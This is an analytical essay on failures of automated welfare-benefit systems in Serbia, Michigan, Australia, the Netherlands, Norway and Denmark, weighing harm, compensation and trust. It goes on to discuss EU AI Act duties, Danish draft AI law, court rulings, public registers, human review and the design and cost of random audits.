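A 11 attributes the whole fall of about 61,000 since February 2022 to the Social Card law. That is a net change, which includes people who found work, moved away or died. Before the registry, the number was falling by roughly 9,000 a year. Four more years at that rate would account for about 36,000 of the 61,000, leaving about 25,000 that the earlier trend doesn't explain. Some of those people may have owned property that disqualified them, but the figure also leaves out anyone who was wrongly removed but would have stayed on the old trend, so it is only a rough guide to the number of errors.

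### The government's reply and the court's silence

The government said the registry would distribute assistance more fairly and give it better control over benefits, and it rejected Amnesty International's findings. Officials attribute the fall in recipients to a stronger economy, according to the Oman Observer's *The poorest miss out in digital system*. The China-CEE Institute (2024) quotes a defence of the registry on the grounds that numbers were already declining and that social workers can now see property a person owns anywhere in Serbia, not only where they were born or live. These points are reasonable and the table partly supports them, but recipient numbers fell almost three times as fast in the registry's first 17 months as before it. The government could show how much of that fall was due to errors by commissioning an independent review of a sample of the flagged cases.

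A 11 asked the Constitutional Court in April 2022 to review the law, and more than four years later the court still hadn't ruled. Amnesty International and seven other organisations submitted a legal opinion supporting the challenge, in which they argued that the law restricts the right to social security of those who need it most, particularly Roma (ESCR-Net, *Serbia challenges discriminatory government algorithms in court*). A 11 has also been trying to obtain the registry's source code, and was waiting for the ministry's third decision on the same request (A 11 Initiative, *The continuing saga*).

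Few recipients use the ordinary appeals process. A 11 counts 1,818 appeals since the registry began. Someone who loses assistance has 15 days to appeal. Anyone who misses the deadline must wait three months to reapply and loses about €300 in benefits.

### Thin benefits are not the same as low trust

Michigan and Serbia are better tests of thin benefits than of low trust. Few Americans trust the federal government, but people in Michigan may have felt differently about their state government in 2013. The OECD's trust survey doesn't cover Serbia. Low trust and thin benefits may also go together, because voters who distrust the state may not want to give it much money. Their effects would then be hard to separate even with better data.

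Software can harm fewer people where fewer people receive benefits. Amnesty International estimates that strict rules exclude about 250,000 poor people in Serbia from the benefits system, and the registry cannot take away assistance they never had. But those people are poor and without help, so the smaller number of errors is hardly an advantage.

The amounts are also smaller, though this can be misleading. Suppose that losing a given percentage of income hurts equally at any income, as economists often assume. The harm is then

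harm = ln(income before ÷ income after).

A Danish household that loses €300 of its €3,000 monthly income suffers a harm of 0.11. A Serbian woman who loses €97 of her €150 monthly income suffers a harm of 1.04, about ten times as much. An estimate in euros would rank the Danish loss higher, because it is more than three times as much money.

People who expect little from the state may also feel less betrayed when it fails them. That could reduce the harm from lost trust, but also the pressure to fix the problem. The Dutch cabinet resigned over its scandal, whereas Serbia's registry is still running. Michigan does not fit this pattern well, since public criticism there helped end the failure within two years.

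### The cases side by side

The table compares Michigan and Serbia with the Dutch, Australian and Nordic cases. The figures for people covered measure different things, so they are only a rough guide to scale.

| Case | People covered | People harmed | Years until stopped | Refunds and compensation | Measured change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, childcare benefits | 6 million households (all allowances) | 43,175 recognised parents | 14 | €6.9 billion by end of 2025, including running costs | Parliament: 40% in 2019, 42% in 2021, 30% in 2022 |
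| Australia, Robodebt | No total; 866,857 possible overpayments at the start | about 433,000 | 4 | about A$1.4 billion, some still unpaid | Public services: 58% to 62% in the year to mid-2025; no figure from before the scheme |
| Norway, benefits abroad | No figure | at least 7,510 | 7 or 25 | No total | Nav's users: 71% in 2022, the same as before the pandemic |
| Denmark, fraud models | 2.4 million | Unknown | Not stopped | None known | National government: 44% in both 2023 and 2025 |
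| Michigan, MiDAS | No figure | about 40,000 | just under 2 | about US$41 million | Not measured |
| Serbia, Social Card | 211,266 | Unknown; recipients fell by 61,000 | Not stopped after 4 | None known | Not measured |

None of the trust figures isolates the effect of the failure. Dutch trust fell in 2022 for several reasons, and the other three series show no lasting fall. For Michigan, the closest thing to a measurement comes from Longoni and colleagues, who found that Americans who read about the state's false fraud findings became warier of another state's algorithm. That shows how people react to a news story, but nobody seems to have surveyed the 40,000 people affected.

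The cases differ most clearly in what the state paid. Michigan paid about $1,000 in refunds and settlement for each person wrongly accused. Australia paid about A$3,300, and the Netherlands €160,000 for each recognised parent, including running costs.

### What a large compensation bill means

A failure can cost a state a lot because it did great harm or because the state accepted responsibility for it. Suppose the same error does €100 million of harm in two countries. The first compensates 90% of it and spends €20 million finding and assessing the victims, for a total of €110 million. The second compensates 10% and spends €2 million on finding and assessing them, for a total of €12 million.

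| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the state | €110 million | €12 million |
| Loss left with victims | €10 million | €90 million |
| Total failure cost | €120 million | €102 million |

The failure looks nine times as expensive in the first country's budget. Its total failure cost is higher by only €18 million, the extra amount it spent on administration, and that spending helped its victims recover €80 million more. Ranking countries by compensation would therefore make the first country's failure look worse even though it responded better.

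The Netherlands compensated victims more generously than Michigan did, which explains part of the gap between them. Michigan's courts excluded people who did not sue within six months, while the Dutch state promised every recognised parent at least €30,000. But Dutch parents also had much larger debts. A better measure of how well a state corrects itself would be the share of victims' losses that it repays. The lawyer for Michigan's class action says his clients will get back more than 100% of their losses, but they are a small minority of the people MiDAS accused.

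A state that pays little for one failure also has less reason to prevent the next. Michigan's penalty fund grew by more than three times what the state has paid MiDAS victims. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *MiUI Unemployment Update* puts the launch of the new benefits system later in 2026, eleven years after the agency turned off the automatic accusations.

### An illustrative estimate

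A simple formula for the direct harm is

direct harm = people covered × yearly error rate × years until stopped × average loss.

The following numbers are invented to show how the formula works. The broad system makes fewer errors per person, but people take longer to stop it, perhaps because they trust it.

| | Broad system | Narrow, sloppier system |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | 2,000,000 | 400,000 |
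| Yearly error rate | 0.2% | 1% |
| Years until stopped | 4 | 2 |
| Average loss | €3,000 | €3,000 |
| **Direct harm** | **€48 million** | **€24 million** |

Each system harms 4,000 people a year, so the broad one does twice as much harm only because it runs for twice as long. The narrow system does more harm per person covered, at €60 compared with €24 for the broad one.

Now suppose that the country with the broad system collects €100 billion a year in tax, and that lost trust cuts this by 0.1%. That adds €100 million a year, more than the direct harm of both systems together. The result depends almost entirely on this percentage and on how long the fall lasts:

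| Fall in tax revenue | Lost in one year | Lost in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | €1 million | €5 million |
| 0.01% | €10 million | €50 million |
| 0.1% | €100 million | €500 million |
| 1% | €1 billion | €5 billion |

Lost trust adds little to the cost of a failure if it reduces tax revenue by 0.001%, but makes up nearly all of the cost if it reduces revenue by 1%. The Danish audit experiment makes a 1% fall implausible, because income that only the taxpayer reports is only about 3% of the total. If that income also provided about 3% of tax revenue, people would have to hide a third of it to cause a 1% fall, and about a thirtieth to cause a 0.1% fall. A 0.1% fall is possible, but there is no good evidence that a welfare scandal has ever caused one.

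The lost revenue also isn't all lost to society, since tax evaders keep the money. If raising a euro of tax costs the public €1.20, replacing €100 million would cost society an extra €20 million a year. At that rate, the harm from lost trust would take between two and three years to outweigh the broad system's direct harm.

People in the country with the narrow system could lose trust as well. Suppose this country also collects €100 billion, revenue falls for one year in both countries, and all of the lost revenue counts as a cost. If revenue falls by 0.1% in the country with the broad system and 0.05% in the one with the narrow system, the total costs are €148 million and €74 million. If the percentages are swapped, the narrow system costs more, at €124 million against €98 million. To choose between these results, researchers would need to compare what people declared to the tax authority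 before and after a failure in both kinds of country. No study seems to have done this for any of the six cases.

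## What oversight does a high-trust welfare state need?

The harm from a faulty benefit system grows with every year it runs, so a government can reduce that harm by finding errors sooner. A high-trust state particularly needs checks that don't depend on complaints. Some Norwegians did complain about Nav, but the officials and judges who handled their cases mostly assumed that Nav had read the law correctly. European law will soon require some useful checks on AI, but the EU's AI Act doesn't cover most fixed-rule software, and its main duties for benefit agencies don't start until December 2027.

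Different failures call for different checks:

| What went wrong | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful rule | Robodebt's income averaging | Independent lawyers approve the rule before launch, and review it when the agency loses a case |
| Wrong data | Serbian cars long since sold for scrap | An official confirms the facts with the recipient before stopping a payment |
| Biased scoring | The Dutch risk model | Random checks, with published error rates for each group |
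| Recipients had to disprove debts | Robodebt and MiDAS | No recovery until an official has confirmed the debt |
| Victims stayed silent | Norwegians who accepted Nav's demands | Random audits and automatic repayment |
| Courts deferred to the agency | The Dutch all-or-nothing rule | Lawsuits by organisations, with access to the rules behind decisions |

A state that audits only its algorithms could repeat either the Norwegian or the Dutch scandal. Software tests would not have caught the errors in Norway or the all-or-nothing rule in the Netherlands, because the problem was in the law or in how officials and judges interpreted it.

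### What the AI Act requires of benefit agencies

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts the strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that public authorities use to assess who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. In *AI i den offentlige sektor*, Küçüksu and Olsen list what an authority must do before and while using such a system. It must register the system in an EU database and assign oversight to people with the necessary skills, authority and support. It must also tell people that it is using the system on them, and explain the system's part in a decision if they ask. Under these rules, the mother in Copenhagen would learn that a model had picked her out, which Danish administrative law doesn't currently guarantee.

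A public authority must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment has to describe whom the system will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what the authority will do if something goes wrong. This could expose a discriminatory indicator before it hurts anybody. But the authority assesses its own project, often after spending money on it, so it has some reason to find the risks acceptable.

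The act exempts systems that don't materially influence a decision, such as those that only do narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. An agency can't use this exemption for a system that profiles people, and a fraud score is a kind of profile. The agency might still argue that a model that only chooses which cases to check doesn't assess eligibility at all, and regulators or courts will have to settle that question.

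These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that this group includes systems that control access to essential services.

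Public authorities may have even longer to bring older high-risk systems into line with the EU AI Act. The act's original text gave them until 2 August 2030, unless a system's design changed significantly before then. On that timetable, a fraud model that a Danish agency has used since 2019 could run for several more years without a rights assessment.

The EU AI Act has banned social scoring since February 2025. The ban covers systems that score people over time on their behaviour or personal traits, if the score leads to bad treatment that is either in an unrelated context or out of proportion to what they did. A model that uses benefit records to check benefit claims probably falls outside the ban. The case against a Danish model would be stronger if the model used facts from an unrelated part of someone's life, or if an investigation itself caused serious hardship.

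A larger gap in the act is that its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Robodebt and the decision trees in Michigan would probably have fallen outside that definition, so a European agency could build something similar without being subject to any of the duties described above, though it would still have to obey data protection and administrative law.

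### When must a person make the decision?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data whatever kind of software an agency uses. Article 22 bans decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. The most important exception for a benefits agency applies when national law authorises the decision and protects the people concerned.

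An agency can't always avoid the ban by having a person sign the decision. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can be an automated decision if the score decisively influences what happens next. Küçüksu and Olsen think this also applies to public authorities, but add that nobody knows exactly when an automated step becomes decisive. In a later case, the court held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles behind an automated decision about them.

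The Swedish employment service may be close to the line, since its officials need to give separate reasons only if they depart from the software's recommendation. The Dutch risk model is harder to classify. Caseworkers never saw its scores and made every decision themselves. But new applicants whom the model selected received no money during the review, so being selected could seriously harm them before a caseworker reached a decision.

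Finland has some of the clearest national rules on automated decisions. According to Küçüksu and Olsen, authorities may fully automate only straightforward decisions that require no discretion, and only with software that follows fixed rules. They can use machine learning to support an official but not to replace one. They must also document how they check the quality of automated decisions, and a named official must sign the documents on which the system relies. In most cases, people must be able to request a free review by a human.

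Fixed rules make it easier to trace a decision back to the law, which is a good reason to prefer them. But a Finnish-style ban on learned models would not have stopped Robodebt, since income averaging is a fixed rule. Requiring an official to sign the rule might have helped more, because the official would have had a reason to ask lawyers whether it was lawful, and investigators would later have known whom to question.

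Norway took a more permissive approach in its new public administration act, which the government proposed in April 2025. Authorities may automate casework if they meet the usual legal requirements, but they need specific authority for decisions covered by Article 22. The act refers to "automation" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the same principles apply to a simple calculation and a learned model. These rules would still give little protection if an agency misunderstood the usual legal requirements, as Nav did.

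Australia's reforms also cover ordinary software. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to seek a review, and let independent experts inspect the business rules. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit these decisions. The government accepted these proposals, at least in principle, in November 2023 and consulted on a legal framework a year later.

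From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law requires federal agencies and many companies to describe in their privacy policies the significant decisions that computer programs make or help to make. This rule would have covered Robodebt. But few people read privacy policies, and disclosure would not have helped a casual worker find five-year-old payslips.

Changes to Australia's tribunals may matter more. The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal in October 2024, and the Royal Commission had recommended that it publish first-instance social security rulings that reach significant legal conclusions. Robodebt continued despite repeated tribunal defeats partly because the rulings were not published. If the new tribunal publishes them, lawyers can learn that someone elsewhere in the country has already won the same argument.

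### Denmark's draft AI law

Danish agencies have ambitious plans for AI, but their legal authority to use it is often uncertain. The data protection authority, Datatilsynet, considers AI a particularly intrusive way to process personal data. In its view, a law that lets caseworkers use someone's data to reach a decision does not necessarily let software analyse the same data to help them.

A private company developed a tool called Asta to predict how long newly unemployed people would need help from a job centre. In 2022, Datatilsynet said municipalities needed a specific legal basis to use it. The law authorised a similar tool built by a government agency but not Asta, and the company withdrew Asta. In 2023, Datatilsynet reached a similar conclusion about software that Copenhagen wanted to use to find people who needed rehabilitation.

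Küçüksu and Olsen object that the authority described the dangers of AI in general without explaining what made the Copenhagen system more intrusive. Municipalities have become so cautious that some have closed systems for fear of breaking the law. Denmark started 40 public-sector AI trials between 2020 and 2022. Of the 22 that had finished when consultants evaluated them, only six went into use. Legal uncertainty was the second most common obstacle, after problems with data. Some of the abandoned systems may have been bad, but others might have helped people get treatment sooner.

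So far, Denmark has mostly dealt with this by authorising one use at a time. KL's *Ny AI-hjemmel til kommunernes behandling af personoplysninger i beskæftigelsesindsatsen*, a presentation by the association of Danish municipalities, describes an order from 1 February 2026 that lets municipalities use AI in employment services. A separate bill covered applications for extra student support because of a disability. Authorising uses separately forces somebody to consider each one, but it is slow, and lawmakers would need to act again for the next system.

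The government proposed a general law in February 2026 but dropped the draft when it called an election. The new government published another version on 14 September, according to *Forslag til lov om offentlige myndigheders og organers udvikling og anvendelse* (2026) by Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, the Agency for Digital Government. The draft would give public authorities and bodies general authority to develop and use AI when they process personal data as part of their work. An agency would no longer need separate authorisation for AI in the laws it administers, such as those on housing support or sick pay.

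The most detailed criticism, DSAM's *Høringssvar vedr. udkast til forslag til lov om udvikling og anvendelse* (2026), concerns the February draft. DSAM, the Danish society for general practice, supports a general legal basis but objects that the draft let ministers decide which safeguards should apply to sensitive data and whether to restrict people's rights, including the right to see or delete their data. Ministerial orders don't go through the same parliamentary scrutiny as laws. A minister could therefore decide whether the mother in Copenhagen may see the data a model used about her.

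DSAM also wanted the software to record automatically which data it used, what result it produced and which version of the model was running. This is sensible because developers often change their models. Without such a record, an agency that discovers a fault in one version can't tell which people it affected, and may be unable to reproduce a result that someone wants to challenge.

The February draft defined decision support as a recommendation that a person considers when making a professional judgement. According to its explanatory notes, staff might give the recommendation more weight than their own judgement, and the boundary between decision support and automated decisions was still unclear. DSAM asked the government to specify how it would ensure that staff still exercised their own judgement, particularly under time pressure.

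The September draft has attracted similar criticism. In Computerworld's *Ekspert* (2026), David Ulrik Kristiansen, the founder of a cybersecurity firm, warns that the draft doesn't say clearly enough how people will stay in control, and that it "invites illegal practice". This is one adviser's opinion, but it suggests that the redraft has not resolved the problem DSAM raised. Telecompaper's *Denmark publishes draft bill on use of AI by public organisations* reports that Datatilsynet said it would examine what had changed since the earlier version. Comments closed on 12 October 2026. The draft can become law only if the government presents a bill and parliament passes it.

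Küçüksu and Olsen also favour a general law, but they want it to name the uses it forbids and set conditions for the riskier ones. Such limits matter because, as Jørgensen and Pedersen (2026) explain in *Menneskerettigheder & AI*, flexible rules shift the job of weighing people's rights from lawmakers to the organisations that use the technology, which makes effective supervision more important. A general authority makes sense for software that drafts meeting notes, but it would be safer for parliament itself to set the minimum safeguards for software that helps decide whom to investigate.

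### Who supervises the AI Act in Denmark?

Denmark has supervisors for the AI Act's bans but was slower to appoint them for the rest of the act. The first bill, from February 2025, divided the work among Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, Datatilsynet and the Court Administration, according to *New bill on designation of national competent authorities*, a summary by the law firm Horten. The minister told the Danish parliament that the supervisors would be able to demand information, carry out inspections and issue temporary bans, and that offenders could face fines.

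Digitaliseringsstyrelsen has used some of these powers and reports that it has finished its first inspections for banned AI practices (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026).

A wider law, which would also have covered the supervision of high-risk systems, was due to take effect in August 2026. KL's *Høringssvar om forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser* (2025) warned that several supervisors could cause confusion. The bill then lapsed because of the March election. When the act's transparency rules took effect in August, Denmark had still not decided who would enforce them, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). The ministry said it expected to reintroduce the bill as soon as possible in the new parliamentary year. Johan Busse, who chairs the Danish Data Ethics Council, objected that someone who finds an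 unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain.

The delay matters less for benefits than the choice of supervisor, because the high-risk duties don't start for another year. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen enforces limits on AI, but it also published the draft law that would make it easier for public bodies to use AI. It may do both jobs well, but an agency that helps the government spread a technology is badly placed to stop a flagship government project. In a country where officials tend to trust each other, it would be better for a body with no role in promoting AI to enforce the limits.

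### A court that stopped a system

The Dutch SyRI case shows that a court can stop a risk-scoring system without waiting for a victim to prove a false accusation. SyRI, short for "system risk indication", let public bodies combine work, tax, benefits, housing, debt and other data to identify people who might be committing fraud. Authorities used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil rights organisations and the trade union federation FNV sued the state.

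On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that the state has a legitimate interest in fighting benefit fraud and may use new technology to do so. But the government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, so neither the people concerned nor the court could check how it worked. The court also saw a risk that the system would discriminate by linking people to a poor neighbourhood. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

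The same Dutch state was winning cases against parents over childcare allowance until October 2019. One difference is that each parent was contesting her own debt under a rule the highest court had already approved, while the organisations in the SyRI case could ask whether the whole system was lawful, and could afford to do so. Letting organisations bring such cases is therefore a good remedy when victims stay silent, and a partial one when judges defer to the state.

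The ruling is a limited model. It concerned a secret system under a vague law, so a government could respond by publishing more detail and writing a clearer law while still scoring the same people. It also did not address the risk models that other Dutch agencies used. The most relevant part for Denmark is that the court held the secrecy against the state, since UDK also refuses to disclose the details of its models, on the grounds that this would help fraudsters.

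### What can a public register do?

In December 2022 the Dutch government opened a public register in which agencies describe their algorithms, including the purpose, the data and the legal basis. Journalists and researchers can use it as a starting point for investigations. If such a register had listed nationality among the childcare model's inputs, the model might have drawn attention years earlier.

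A register is only useful if agencies fill it in. In October 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that central government organisations had told it about 433 AI systems, of which only 5% were in the register. Some were experiments or internal tools that few people would care about, but someone reading the register couldn't have known what was missing. The Court of Audit found the gap by asking agencies directly, which is a better check than waiting for them to volunteer the information.

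Denmark has no overall list of the AI its public bodies use. The Danish Institute for Human Rights considers this a problem for the rule of law and recommends a public register of every profiling model that authorities use on citizens. It also recommends impact assessments early in each project and at intervals afterwards, both for systems that support decisions and for those that fully automate them. Repeated assessments are important because a model that treats two groups alike at first may stop doing so after developers retrain it.

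The Danish parliament's ombudsman has begun to ask for some of this information. Folketingets Ombudsmand's *Storskalaprojekter mv* (2026), a letter of 16 August, asks the digital ministry to explain three large public-sector AI projects and to list its other AI projects that span several state bodies, along with the current status of each. The ombudsman can open such general inquiries without a complaint, so this check works even if the people harmed by software don't know it. But the ombudsman can only criticise and recommend, and a list of projects doesn't show how often they fail.

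Even a complete register would mostly help with hidden systems. The all-or-nothing rule and Nav's requirement to stay in Norway were never secret. Many people knew about them and assumed they were lawful.

### Do human reviewers catch errors?

Most of these legal safeguards rely on a person noticing when the software is wrong. In fields such as aviation and medicine, people often defer too readily to automated advice, a tendency known as automation bias. A systematic review found the effect fairly robust across fields.

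The evidence from public administration is more mixed. In three experiments in the Netherlands, with 2,854 participants, people were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find this pattern, possibly because the childcare benefits scandal had just made them more alert to discrimination.

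These results offer only limited reassurance, because somebody who defers equally to computers and experts can miss the errors of both. The participants also made only a few decisions in an experiment, whereas a caseworker who has seen the software get 500 cases right may stop checking closely. Other research has found that people who see an algorithm make a mistake lose confidence in it faster than they would in a person. Reviewers could therefore approve everything the software recommends until the first scandal, then ignore its advice even when it is good.

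Real cases are not reassuring either. In Michigan, 44% of the fraud findings that involved an investigator were still wrong.

A caseworker who reviews eighty AI summaries a day has less than six minutes for each, including the decision, so she can't check a summary against a long file.

An agency can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by adding test cases with known errors to their normal work. Suppose the software is wrong in 2% of cases and reviewers catch 30% of the planted errors. If they do equally well on real cases, 1.4% of all decisions will still be wrong after review. The agency could then give one group of reviewers more time, or have them read the file before seeing the software's answer, and check whether that group catches more errors.

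Written instructions alone also seem to be weak. Datatilsynet has received many reports of staff at public bodies and companies entering people's personal data into public AI tools against internal rules. Datatilsynet's *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (2026), published on 1 December, concludes that guidelines are often not enough. The agency wants organisations that handle a lot of personal data to add technical barriers and make sure they work, for example by logging how staff use AI and carrying out random checks. These cases concern data protection, not wrong benefit decisions, but the lesson probably carries over. Busy caseworkers will sometimes fail to follow a rule to "use their own judgement" if nobody checks.

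### Do safeguards make people trust government AI more?

In two survey experiments, Kleizen, Van Dooren and colleagues found that telling members of the public about ethics measures in government AI projects had little or no effect on their trust in the projects or their support for them (*Do citizens trust trustworthy artificial intelligence?*, 2023). The measures included legal compliance, human involvement, limits on data collection and protection against discrimination. People's existing trust in government, their trust in AI and their concerns about privacy were much better predictors of trust and support.

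This seems to conflict with the American finding that human oversight stopped people from generalising one algorithm's failure to another. But those participants had just read about a serious failure, which gave them a reason to care about oversight, and they rated how likely mistakes were, not how much they trusted a project. General promises about ethics may also be as unconvincing as an easy apology.

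Oversight should therefore be judged by the errors it prevents. An agency that chooses safeguards for their effect on opinion polls may well prefer a cheap ethics statement to an expensive audit, since neither will change the polls much. The temptation is greater in a high-trust country, where people may not ask for proof because they already trust the agency.

### How many cases does an audit need?

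A random audit, in which experts decide a sample of past cases again, can find errors that nobody has complained about. If a share e of all decisions is wrong and the experts check n of them, then

chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

If 1% of decisions are wrong, a check of 299 cases has a 95% chance of finding at least one error, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.05. The sample size needed is practically the same whether an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year or five million. At an hour per case, the audit would take one caseworker about eight weeks.

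| Share of decisions that are wrong | Cases needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Chance of finding one in 299 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | almost 100% |
| 1% | 299 | 95% |
| 0.5% | 598 | 78% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 26% |

The last row shows the main weakness. If UDK wrongly decided the payments of 0.1% of its 2.4 million recipients, an audit of 299 would probably miss all 2,400 of them. The agency should therefore take separate samples from the groups that errors would harm most, such as people it has asked to repay money or people with irregular wages. A fault that affects 0.1% of all recipients might affect 5% of those with two employers, and a sample of 59 of their files would then probably find it.

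Comparing groups takes larger samples. An auditor needs about 2,300 cases from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1% and 2%. That is a lot of work for a small municipality but manageable for a national agency over a few years. The agency could then publish both groups' error rates and how often it or the appeals board reverses decisions. To compare groups, it may need information on ethnicity or health, which data protection law restricts. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Digital Omnibus extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, so the law should be less of an obstacle than before.

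The formula also assumes that the experts recognise every error they see. If they recognise only half, they need 598 cases instead of 299 to have the same chance of detecting a 1% error rate. If they follow the same mistaken instructions as the caseworkers, they will miss the resulting errors however many cases they check. Nav's staff could have rechecked thousands of decisions on benefits abroad and approved nearly all of them. At least some auditors should therefore work outside the agency and check decisions against the law itself, including EU law.

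### Stopping, confirming and repaying

Oversight must be able to correct errors as well as find them. At the 60% error rate that Robodebt's pilot implied, a random check of four cases has a 97% chance of finding at least one bad debt. Australian government officials had already seen strong evidence that income averaging was unreliable, so the government needed somebody who could stop the scheme when the department would not, rather than a better audit.

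Someone outside the agency should have the power to halt a system, whether it uses AI or fixed rules. Denmark's AI supervisors can issue temporary bans, but their powers come from the AI Act and would not cover a faulty calculation rule. Stopping a whole payment system could do more harm than the error, because people would go without money. The power should make it possible to suspend new debts and fraud accusations while payments continue.

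The power should also have a trigger, because officials can always find reasons to wait for more evidence. A law could require an outside review when an audit finds that more than, say, 2% of debts are wrong, or when a tribunal rejects the same practice twice. After the second rejection, the agency would have to appeal or apply the ruling to everyone in the same position. In Norway, Nav could settle one person's case and leave its instructions unchanged.

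Requiring a person to confirm each debt before the agency collects it would prevent much of the harm from shifting the burden of proof. That person would have to identify evidence that the recipient owes the money, not merely note that the recipient hasn't replied. If the recipient appeals, the agency should pause collection. The mother in Copenhagen would then keep her housing support while the agency found out whose income record it had used.

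Automatic repayment is the best remedy for victims who stay silent. After finding a faulty rule, the agency searches for every affected record, recalculates it and returns the money without requiring an application. Few people registered for the second Robodebt settlement, which suggests how important it is not to require an application. Automatic repayment is easier in Denmark than in most countries because its agencies have linked registers and a standard account for paying each resident.

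Automatic repayment can't cover every loss. A register doesn't show that someone took out an expensive loan or lost a home because of a false debt, so victims would still need to apply for compensation for those losses. Automatic repayment also works less well for mistakes in AI-written summaries, because those mistakes are hard to search for, and it may give some people money they aren't owed.

### What would the checks cost?

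Confirming debts by hand is probably the most expensive of these checks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency sends 100,000 repayment demands a year for an average of 5,000 kroner, and an official needs half an hour to confirm each one. That is 50,000 hours of work, or about 31 full-time officials. If each official costs 600,000 kroner a year, the total is nearly 19 million kroner, about 4% of the 500 million demanded. Checking a 200-kroner debt would cost almost as much as the debt itself, so the agency might do better to cancel debts that small.

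The agency would also collect some real debts later, and some people would spend the money in the meantime. Limits on the number of cases would lose more, since an agency with few staff would have to leave many overpayments alone. Taxpayers could fairly object to paying for them. But some of the savings an agency expects from unchecked debts aren't real, as the Australian government found when it had to return the money.

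Safeguards can also stop useful AI. Denmark's abandoned trials included systems meant to help people, and someone who misses early rehabilitation because of a legal disagreement over a database is also harmed. This is a good reason to match the checks to the danger. A model used to suggest who should be offered extra help still needs testing, since it can miss people, but it doesn't need the same controls as one that leads to debts, investigations or lost income.

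Audits are cheap by comparison, but they need experienced caseworkers, whom an agency may let go once software decides the ordinary cases. If automation frees 100 full-time posts and the agency keeps five for audits, it gives up 5% of the planned saving in posts. If each of those five people works 1,600 hours a year and each case takes an hour, they could check 8,000 decisions a year, enough for two separate audits of 299 cases every month.
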